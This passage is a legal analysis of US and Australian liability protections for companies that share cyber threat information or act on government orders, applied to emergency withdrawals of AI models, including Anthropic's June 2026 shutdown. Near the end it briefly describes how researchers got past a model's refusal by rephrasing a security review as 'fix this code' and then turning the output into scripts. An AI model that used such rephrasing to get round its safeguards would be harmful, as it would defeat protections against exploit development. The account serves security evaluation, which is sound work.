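A company that sends cyber threat indicators to the federal government electronically generally has to use a Department of Homeland Security system to qualify for liability protection, with exceptions for follow-up messages and for communications with its own regulator. The committee also wanted to protect telephone calls, letters and meetings, so a developer's lawyer could describe the attack with some confidence when the official called.

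The immunity bars suits "for" monitoring, sharing or receiving information, but a customer who lost access to a model would be suing over that loss. The developer could point out that it acted on a warning received under the Act, though the wording does not cover everything a company does after a warning.

### Limits on what the government can do with the information

Companies also worry about what officials will do with a report. Information that companies share under the Act is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Officials may use it for cybersecurity, for preventing death or serious economic harm, and for a few other listed purposes, including prosecuting identity theft and espionage. They may not use it directly to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them,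 but they may draw on it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

This last limit could matter in a dispute over withdrawing a model. If a developer reported that criminals were abusing its model, and officials used the report to order the model offline, the developer would argue that selling the model is a lawful activity. The officials would answer that they were preventing serious harm, which is one of the listed purposes. Both arguments are reasonable, so a careful lawyer might advise the developer to report less than it knows.

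The Act does not stop plaintiffs from using a warning as evidence in a private lawsuit, so injured patients could still use the official's call against a developer that left its model running. Congress gave mandatory incident reports more protection in a 2022 law, which bars plaintiffs from using the reports themselves as evidence.

### The antitrust exemption

Companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or give each other "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cyber threat. Four developers that agreed to switch off their models might claim they were assisting each other.

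The exemption covers comparing evidence of the attack, but probably not a joint shutdown. The committee wrote that it did not want to protect anticompetitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity". The Act also does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning". Customers could call a joint refusal to serve them a boycott, and a developer that tells a rival which models it will take offline next week is arguably sharing its competitive plans.

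### Sharing is voluntary

The government cannot use the Act to make a company hand over information, and it cannot make a grant or contract depend on whether a company shares indicators. Companies are not liable for choosing not to take part, so a warning under the Act is only a request.

Under the enacted liability section, the Act also creates no duty to share information and no duty to "warn or act" after receiving it. This slightly helps a developer that gets a warning and hesitates, because patients could not base a claim on the Act itself, though they could still sue for negligence under state law.

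### Would the Act protect a developer that switched off a model?

The developer's best argument is that switching off a model is a defensive measure. The Act's definition of that term includes any "action" applied to a computer system that prevents or mitigates a known threat, and the Act authorises companies to operate such measures on their own systems.

However, the authority covers only measures that protect the company's own rights or property, or those of an organisation that has consented in writing. In the example, it is the hospitals that need protection, so unless they had all consented, the developer would have to argue that it was protecting its own systems from abuse, which is partly true but not why the official called.

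The definition also excludes measures that make someone else's system unusable, or substantially harm it, without the owner's consent. A software company whose product stopped working that night would say the developer had done this to its product. The developer could answer that it had only turned off its own computers. The committee accepted that defensive measures might affect other networks, provided they did not cause substantial harm. The developer would probably win this argument if the product were a chatbot that recommends recipes, but might well lose if it were hospital scheduling software.

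Even if the developer won both arguments, it would have no immunity. The Act authorises defensive measures, but its liability section covers only monitoring and the sharing or receipt of information. The committee deliberately left defensive measures under existing law because they "may have significant impact on those networks or in physical space". A hospital being unable to schedule its patients is a good example of such an impact.

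A developer's contractual promise to keep a model available is still enforceable, subject to any excuses in the contract, because the Act provides that it does not amend or supersede any current or future contract. The Act does override state laws that restrict or expressly regulate an activity it authorises. The developer could claim that this preempts a breach-of-contract suit because the suit restricts its right to defend its systems, but the claim would fail because of the clause on contracts.

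The table applies the Act to what a developer might do after the official's call.

| What the developer does | Does the Act authorise it? | Does the Act block lawsuits over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches its own systems for signs of the attack | Yes, though the committee's reading could exclude searches that protect only outsiders | Yes, if it follows the Act |
| Sends the technical details to officials or other developers | Yes, after removing unrelated personal information it knows about | Yes, if it follows the Act |
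| Blocks the attackers' accounts | Probably, as a defensive measure | No |
| Switches the model off for everyone | Doubtful | No |
| Agrees with competitors that all will switch off | No | No |
| Receives the warning and leaves the model running | It needs no authority | Only claims about receiving the warning |

Even if the liability section were amended to cover defensive measures, the developer would still have to show that a complete shutdown qualified as one, and the clause preserving contracts would remain.

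### Did the protection lead companies to share more?

The best public figures concern Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that the Department of Homeland Security built to exchange cyber threat indicators automatically. The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that participation had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% over the same period.

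The immunity did not change between those years, so something else caused the fall. Officials mainly blamed a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The inspector general also found that the department had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A follow-up report in September 2025 found that the volume had recovered in 2024 but the system relied on a few partners.

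Few private organisations contributed in the early years. In June 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sharing indicators through the system. Receiving other people's warnings is useful and costs little, but a company that sends its own has to pay someone to prepare them, and immunity does not offset that expense.

These numbers are a poor measure of the Act as a whole, because it also protects companies when they exchange warnings by email, by telephone and through industry groups. The automated system did not exist before the Act, so nobody can compare its use with and without the immunity. The figures do show that most companies did not use this free government system even with immunity.

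The Act's expiry on October 1, 2025 provided a more direct test, because companies went without its protection for new sharing until November 12. Computer Weekly concluded that the effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", but this was a journalist's judgement, not a measurement. Cybersecurity Dive wrote in November 2025 that businesses that had stopped sharing might not want to resume because the new expiry date was close. This suggests that the lapse affected some companies, but the warning that they might not resume was a prediction.

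If the effect was small, the immunity may matter less than its supporters think. But a permanent repeal could have a much larger effect, because the lapse lasted only six weeks and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the Act. According to The National CIO Review's *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*, one Senate bill would have protected companies retroactively if they kept sharing after the expiry. The Act also continued to cover information that companies had shared before it expired.

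This evidence bears only indirectly on emergency withdrawals. Sharing an indicator takes some staff time and rarely upsets a customer, whereas switching off a model immediately costs the developer revenue, whether or not anyone sues. If immunity has had a hard-to-detect effect on decisions to share indicators, it would be optimistic to expect a large effect on decisions to withdraw models. However, a developer's lawyer has a more specific lawsuit to fear after a withdrawal than after sending a list of suspicious addresses.

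### Two lapses and a new deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it, even though the Trump administration, industry and members of both parties supported renewal.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
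| A few days after January 30, 2026 | Lapsed |
| Early February to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week* gives two causes for the first lapse. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, would not accept renewal without new language limiting the government's work against misinformation. House Republicans instead put a short-term renewal into a government funding bill, but Senate Democrats blocked that bill in a dispute over health insurance subsidies.

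Congress restored the Act in the spending law of November 12, 2025, without changing its substance, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act lapsed again when the January deadline passed (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The next spending law changed only the expiry date, moving it to September 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* quotes the amendment). A third spending measure, which Defense One covered in September 2026, extended the Act past that date.

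Accounts differ on what Paul wants. APPA, the trade association for publicly owned electric utilities, describes a 2025 draft that would have renewed the Act for two years, removed the exemption from public-records law and the preemption of state law, and changed key definitions. The National CIO Review reports that the draft would have eliminated companies' legal protections altogether. APPA's account is more detailed, but APPA opposes the changes and its members benefit from the Act. Even under the draft APPA describes, companies would have had to worry that a competitor or journalist could request the records they sent to the government.

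Others in Congress proposed simpler renewals. The House Homeland Security Committee passed a ten-year extension with small changes in September 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that two senators, one from each party, introduced one without changes the following month. Neither ended the dispute, and Defense One described Paul as still routinely resisting extensions without changes a year later.

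Thirty-five industry groups, including banks and utilities, tried again on November 2, 2026, asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They want the extension included in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes as "must-pass". They cited attacks using AI as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Their warning that sharing could suffer is a prediction from businesses that would lose the immunity, but these businesses also know best what their own lawyers advise.

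On December 8, the Act was still due to expire on December 11. That week, a developer had immunity for sharing evidence of an attack, but could not be sure of having it the following week.

### Protection for companies that report incidents

While the Senate argued over the Act, the White House began working on a separate form of protection. Trump's AI task force met on November 12, 2026, and discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Constantin (2026) linked the discussion to the approaching expiry of the 2015 Act in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

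The task force then recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It argued that advances in AI may have made existing security standards outdated. It also wanted fewer duplicate reporting requirements and more protection for infrastructure companies from punitive action by regulators. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which drew on a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

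It is not entirely clear whether AI developers would benefit. The newsletter describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and the Reuters story also concerns infrastructure companies. But LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade press, describes advice to regulators not to punish AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. The newsletter's reading has better support, but a developer whose model broke into someone else's network could also report the incident voluntarily and might then ask for the same leniency.

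A presidential memorandum dated December 7 took up the idea. Bloomberg reported it, and *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms. Agencies are to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information voluntarily, including about incidents they are not legally required to disclose. They are expected to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create. Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report.

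The task force advised giving companies at least 12 months of leniency. The memorandum instead gives agencies 12 months to develop their measures, so a company that reported an incident the day after the memorandum came out could not yet know what protection it would get.

Like the June executive order, the memorandum cannot bar private lawsuits. An agency can promise not to fine a company that reports an incident, and can often write that promise into its own rules. Extending the 2015 Act's immunity, however, would take a vote in Congress. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes the memorandum as an attempt to extend the Act's protection, and that may be its aim.

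An AI developer may have to take a model offline to fix a vulnerability. Under the new policy, a regulator might forgive the developer for the flaw it reported, but customers could still sue over the shutdown.

정 also mentions a government request that neither form of protection covers. The National Security Agency reportedly asked major AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Pausing research is neither sharing an indicator nor reporting an incident. Customers have no obvious contract claim, because they have not paid for that research. But if the companies discussed the request with each other and agreed to pause together, they could not count on the Act's antitrust exemption.

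## Protection for companies that act on a government order

The 2015 Act protects companies for sharing a warning, but not for switching something off in response. Other laws protect companies for actions the government told them to take, such as delaying a customer's order, freezing an account or shutting down equipment. Nearly all of these protections apply only when officials use the powers of the statute that provides them, so a developer's protection can depend on which law an official chooses. The directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 relied on a law that appears to offer no such protection.

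### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence contracts ahead of other work. A company that obeys may deliver another customer's order late, and section 707 protects it if that customer sues. Under that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, no company has to pay damages or penalties for "any act or failure to act" that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying the Act's orders, rules or regulations. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. Unlike phone companies under section 802, the company can rely on it without waiting for the attorney general to file anything.

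This wording would suit a developer well. It covers failures to act, and cutting off a customer is one. If the government barred only some users but the developer had to switch the model off for everyone, the word "indirectly" might cover cutting off the other users. The developer also would not have to work out overnight whether the order was lawful.

Section 707 is in force and has no expiration date, although most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the provisions that do not expire, along with section 708 on agreements between competitors. As of February 2026, the power to issue priority orders was due to expire on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations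 Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to December 11, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the resulting spending law on September 2. If Congress lets the power expire, section 707 will still protect companies that obeyed earlier orders, but officials will no longer be able to issue new ones.

### When an informal request counts as an order

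Although Section 707 mentions orders but not requests, Judge Ainsworth applied it to a campaign of informal pressure in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976).

Eastern had agreed to pay about half a billion dollars for nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which became part of McDonnell Douglas in 1967. Ninety arrived late, by an average of 80 days. McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, because its engine and landing gear suppliers had put military work first.

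Often no official had formally ordered manufacturers to put military orders first. Civil and military aircraft had the same priority rating, and when the Defense Department tried to remove the civil rating at the end of 1965, the whole aviation industry objected. The department backed down, but in return it insisted that manufacturers favour particular military orders when it asked. In a July 1966 letter, the director of the Office of Emergency Planning called this a "voluntary agreement" but said he was asking the commerce secretary to issue directives wherever necessary to guarantee military deliveries. Officials told individual firms that they would get a directive if they resisted a request, and one landing-gear maker telegraphed Douglas that it had "no choice".

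The trial judge told the jury to excuse only delays that formal orders had caused. The jury excused none of the 7,426 days, and Eastern won about $24.6 million.

The appeals court threw out that judgment and ordered a new trial. The purchase contracts excused delays due to "any act of government", and Ainsworth held that both this clause and section 707 covered the informal pressure. The Act does not define "order", and courts had interpreted similar statutes from the two world wars to include politely worded requests from officials who could compel the company if it refused. The test in those cases was "the reality of coercion", whatever form it took.

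Eastern wanted the court to protect only companies that had received a proper written order. Ainsworth thought suppliers would then insist on perfect paperwork before they helped. He quoted a 1921 New York ruling in which the court had no sympathy for a "laggard who feared the financial results under his civilian contracts". Supporters of a shield for AI withdrawals could make the same argument, but the judges were predicting how suppliers would behave and had no evidence that any had held back.

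The decision does not turn every request into an order. In that case, Congress had given the government the power to order exactly what it was requesting, the policy was public, the whole industry followed it, and officials had threatened to use their formal powers. The developer cannot claim that it was coerced if the official who calls about the hospitals has no power to order a shutdown. If the official says an export-control order will arrive in the morning, the developer could use Ainsworth's reasoning to argue that its force majeure clause applies. Section 707 still would not protect the developer, because the threatened order would come under a different act.

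A pending bill could weaken the argument even for requests that rest on the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At other times, officials could not threaten a reluctant company with a priority order. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

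The ruling also matters for how developers write their contracts because it applied California law, which Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen for their American customers. Ainsworth held that an event the contract specifically lists can excuse the seller even if both sides could have foreseen it, while general words such as "beyond its control" normally cover only unforeseen events. OpenAI's clause lists governmental action. Anthropic's clause lists no events, so if the government forces the company to withdraw another model, a customer could argue that such an order had been foreseeable since June 2026.

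Almost six years after Eastern sued, McDonnell Douglas had won the legal argument but still had to prove which delays the government pressure had caused. Eastern blamed bad management. Section 707 reads like an immunity, but here it worked as an affirmative defence that was expensive to litigate.

### A defence does not repay the company

Section 707 can defeat a claim, but the government does not have to reimburse a company that pays one anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court decided this in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), a case about Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

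The government bought Agent Orange from chemical companies under the Defense Production Act between 1964 and 1968. It dictated the formula and compelled one manufacturer, Thompson, to produce the herbicide under threat of fines. In the late 1970s veterans began suing nine manufacturers, alleging that a toxic by-product had made them ill. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial. Hercules contributed about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and together they had spent more than $9 million on their defence.

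Both companies asked the government to reimburse them. Thompson argued that section 707 showed Congress had intended to hold compelled manufacturers harmless. The Court disagreed by six votes to two, finding that the section "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". It also doubted that any official would have agreed to an open-ended indemnity, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress has authorised indemnities for certain contractors in separate statutes with detailed conditions. So if the official on the telephone promises that the government will cover the developer's losses, the developer's lawyer should ask which statute allows that promise.

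Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have let the companies try to prove that the government had implicitly accepted the risk. The companies alleged that the government knew about dangers it had not disclosed, so they could not have included the risk in their price. A developer that withdraws a model because of classified evidence is in a similar position, since it cannot judge how strong the government's reasons are.

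The manufacturers paid $180 million to settle partly because they could not be sure that the defence for suppliers that follow government specifications would protect them. One trial judge had accepted the defence before trial, but his successor had withdrawn that ruling, and the Supreme Court did not endorse the defence until 1988. After the settlement, the appeals court relied on it to rule against nearly 300 plaintiffs who had opted out of the class action and sued separately.

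The scope of section 707 also remains uncertain. In *Hercules*, the Justice Department argued that the section protects companies only from customers whose orders they delayed or displaced to make room for the government's. The Court left the question open. *Defending the Producers*, an article on compelled manufacturing, argues that the section should also block product-liability claims. The statute's wording supports the article's reading, because "any act or failure to act" is not limited to late deliveries. But if the government was right, section 707 might not cover a model withdrawal, since a developer that switches off its model is not delaying other customers' orders to fill the government's. The government's reading would also leave the developer exposed to claims by injured patients, who had never ordered anything from it.

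### The discharge clause in emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad, officials can freeze assets and prohibit transactions. Companies that obey these orders will break promises to their customers. A bank that freezes an account, for example, stops paying out money it owes.

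Congress dealt with this in section 1702(a)(3) of title 50 of the US Code, which has two parts:

- Complying with a "regulation, instruction, or direction" under the Act discharges the company's obligation to the extent of its compliance. If a bank freezes $1 million on the Treasury's instructions, the customer cannot sue it for failing to hand over that money.
- No court can hold anyone liable for what they do, or fail to do, "in good faith" in reliance on the Act or on an instruction under it. This arguably protects a bank that freezes the wrong person's account because the name matches one on a sanctions list.

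An instruction can be less formal than an order. The clause does not require anything in writing, so a telephone call from a Treasury official could be enough if the president had already declared an emergency and delegated the power to the Treasury. But the official would have to tell the company to act, because a company that was free to refuse would struggle to show that it had received an instruction.

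If the government used this Act to withdraw a model, the developer would have strong protection. A customer might object that a chatbot provides "information or informational materials", which the Act does not let the president restrict. Even if a court agreed and struck down the instruction, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had relied on the instruction in good faith.

### Did the June 2026 directive carry a shield?

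This protection probably does not cover compliance with the Anthropic directive, because the Commerce Department issued the directive under a different statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirmed it. The department had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter cited the 2018 act's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

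The 2018 act, which gave export controls a permanent statute, appears to have no equivalent of section 707 or of the good-faith clause in the emergency economic powers act. Exporters used to have the protection of that clause, because the previous export-control statute lapsed in 2001 and presidents kept the controls running mainly under the emergency economic powers act for the next 17 years.

Anthropic could try to claim the old protection by arguing that the letter was also an instruction under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The regulation cited in the letter belongs to a part of the export rules that still lists the act among its legal authorities. Relying on this argument would be risky, however, because neither of the two grounds that Mayer Brown found in the letter was an emergency power.

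The missing shield changes little for most business customers, because the standard contracts already let a developer stop serving them when the law requires it. Federal law would also override any state-law duty to do what the directive prohibited. The missing shield matters more for American customers, whom the directive did not cover. The phrase "directly or indirectly" in Section 707 would have given Anthropic a good defense against their claims, but under the 2018 act the company has to rely on its contracts. Just Security notes that the department does not publish such letters, so customers may be unable to check how much of the shutdown the government required.

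The gap would also matter if a court found the directive unlawful, which is a realistic possibility. Mayer Brown describes three Commerce Department opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, has sued the government to have the directive set aside. If it wins, other customers could argue that no valid law ever stopped Anthropic from serving them. Anthropic's good faith would probably still protect it under ordinary contract law, but section 707 would have given it a much clearer defense because it explicitly covers invalid orders.

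### Good-faith reliance in surveillance law

The Stored Communications Act limits when companies may hand over customers' messages and account records, and the Wiretap Act limits live interception. Both give a company a "complete defense" if it relied in good faith on certain kinds of government authority. The defence applies to claims under those acts "or any other law", so it should also defeat a customer's claim that the disclosure broke a contract.

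The company must have relied on something the statutes list, such as a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena. The document does not have to be valid. In *Sams v. Yahoo!* (2013), the Ninth Circuit protected Yahoo, which had given a customer's account information to a Georgia prosecutor under subpoenas the customer considered invalid. The court held that a company can trust a document that looks valid unless it knows of a defect or something irregular should have alerted it to one.

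The statutes also protect companies that act on certain emergency requests. When someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, and in a few other emergencies, a specially designated officer can ask a phone company for a wiretap before a judge has approved it, but must apply for a court order within 48 hours. A company that relied on the request in good faith keeps its defence even if the judge denies the order.

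This is about as close as US law comes to shielding a company that acts on an official's evening phone call. The company can act at once because its protection does not depend on how the judge rules. The government must justify the emergency within two days, which should discourage officials from inventing one. A law on AI withdrawals could copy this arrangement quite easily.

As they stand, the two acts would help only with the first part of the official's request, for the attackers' account records. The Stored Communications Act also lets a company volunteer information to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. A developer could probably use that exception to hand over the records that evening. Neither act would protect the developer if it switched off the attackers' accounts, let alone the whole model.

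### Immunity in a health emergency

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) gives a much broader immunity to companies that make or distribute vaccines, drugs and other products for a health emergency. The immunity takes effect when the health secretary declares that a disease or other threat is an emergency, or credibly could become one. The declaration specifies the products, activities and period it covers. No official has to ask or order an individual company to act.

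A covered company is then immune, under federal and state law, from claims for losses connected with the use of those products, including death, injury, property damage and business interruption. The declaration can also apply to things companies have already done. The COVID-19 declaration, issued in March 2020, took effect from February 4 of that year.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, a standard that even gross negligence does not meet. The claimant has to prove that the company intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

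Congress also created a compensation fund for people who die or suffer serious physical injury. In principle, the fund solves the main problem with immunity, which is that injured people bear the loss. But by the middle of 2025, it had paid fewer than 100 of the more than 13,000 claims filed over COVID-19 products. A copy of this fund would do little for the customers of a withdrawn AI model, because the fund does not compensate people who have only lost money.

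The PREP Act encourages companies to supply products, so its immunity covers only claims connected to someone's use of a product. Customers who lose access to a model are complaining that they could not use it. The health department broadened the connection in December 2020, when it declared that withholding a scarce product from one person to give it to another could qualify. A company that stopped supplying everybody would have a much weaker case for immunity.

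### Directions to infrastructure operators in Australia

Of these, Australia's rule for critical infrastructure comes closest to a shield for switching something off. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers sectors such as energy, health care and data storage. Since 2021 it has let the government direct an operator to do or stop doing something in response to a serious cyber incident. An operator and its employees are not liable for damages if they comply in good faith. In 2022 Parliament extended this protection to other companies in the operator's group and to contractors that help it comply. An American shield for AI withdrawals would similarly need to cover the software companies and cloud resellers between a developer and a hospital.

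The home affairs minister must first authorise a direction. The incident has to threaten Australia's stability, defence or national security, and the direction has to be proportionate and technically feasible. An official can give the direction orally if writing it down would take too long, but must produce a written record within 48 hours.

The minister must also be satisfied that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. This makes the direction a last resort, but it also gives companies a reason to say they are unwilling, because an operator that readily agrees to help may never receive a direction or the immunity that comes with it. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably ask the government to record that the company is unwilling.

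Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 is far less demanding. It requires phone and internet companies to give officials the help they reasonably need to enforce the law, and it protects the companies from damages claims if they act in good faith. Agencies have used it to have websites blocked without a court order. In 2013 the corporate regulator admitted that while trying to block fraudulent sites, it had also blocked about 250,000 others at the same internet address. Almost all of them had no real content, but an earlier block had taken down the site of a community education group in Melbourne. The internet companies had little reason to check what they were blocking, because the immunity protected them either way. An AI developer whose immunity was as easy to qualify for would have as little reason to ask whether cutting off a few accounts might be enough.

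### The shields compared

| Law | What triggers it | What it bars | Is an informal request enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 707, Defense Production Act | A rule, regulation or order under the Act, even one that later proves invalid | Damages and penalties for complying; possibly only claims by customers whose orders came second | Yes, according to one appeals court, if officials could have compelled the company |
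| Emergency economic powers act | A regulation, instruction or direction after the president declares an emergency | Claims over the obligation that compliance discharged, and liability for acting in good faith | A telephone call might be, but only if the official is telling the company to act |
| Export Control Reform Act | Apparently no shield | Nothing | No |
| Stored Communications and Wiretap Acts | Good-faith reliance on a warrant, a subpoena or another listed authority | All civil and criminal claims over the disclosure or interception | Yes, for an emergency wiretap, though the officer must apply to a court within 48 hours |
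| PREP Act | The health secretary's declaration | Nearly all claims over the use of listed products, except for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct | The company needs no request, but the declaration must cover what it does |
| Australia's critical infrastructure act | A direction that the minister has authorised | Damages for complying in good faith | No, though the direction can be oral |
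| Australia's telecommunications act | A duty to give officials reasonably necessary help | Damages for helping in good faith | Yes, if the help falls within that duty |

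## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. When the company did not, the Commerce Department issued an order, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within five hours. The company had no liability shield designed for this purpose. Because the request and the order came on the same day and covered the same models, the episode is the closest real counterpart to the official's evening phone call.

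### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

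Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

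The times below are Eastern. Most come from Axios and two Anthropic announcements, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12, early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, according to one of them |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
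| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all customers |
| June 26 | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and imposed the controls only as a "last resort", a remark Bracy quotes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a national security threat.

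The two accounts also differ on what officials wanted. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The source at Anthropic said officials demanded that the company take down both models and gave no details of the threat. A request that lets a company repair its product is much milder than a demand to switch it off within 90 minutes.

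Officials seem to have made these demands by telephone. If Anthropic had shut the models down at 2:30 p.m., when the 90 minutes ran out, it might have had nothing in writing to show a customer who sued. By 5:21 p.m. it had a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A lawyer concerned only with customers' contracts would have advised Anthropic to wait for that letter.

Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic waited for this reason. That is only weak evidence that it didn't, because companies keep their lawyers' advice confidential. But Anthropic had another reason to refuse, which it gave publicly and at length.

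### The argument over the evidence

Anthropic did not believe the jailbreak was dangerous. It had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any jailbreak. Its executives made much the same argument to officials on June 12, without success.

Anthropic later tested the claim more thoroughly. In one case, the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

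Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, agreed with Anthropic. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her account that Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems. She said they then asked it to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the answer into scripts that tested the repairs. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly because the shutdown took a good tool away from network defenders.

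Officials gave a different account. One told Axios that other companies' models were less dangerous than Mythos. Others thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic's technical argument was stronger based on what is public.

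A liability shield would not have settled this disagreement. A developer that thinks a request is mistaken has reason to refuse it even if no customer can sue, particularly three days after launching its best product. An agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is might have helped, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

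thezvi thinks the official case was nonsense but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway and argued afterwards. He wants developers to get into the habit of complying first, because a later request may be well founded. He makes an exception for a case where officials clearly know that their stated reason is false. In June 2026, Anthropic had some grounds for suspicion.

### Anthropic's dispute with the administration

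The dispute began over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March. This barred defence contractors from using its models in their work for the military. Anthropic, the first American company to receive that designation, challenged it in court.

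Relations improved in April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the limited release of an earlier Mythos model. They worsened again when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If that is right, the jailbreak may have been more an opportunity to issue the order than the reason for it.

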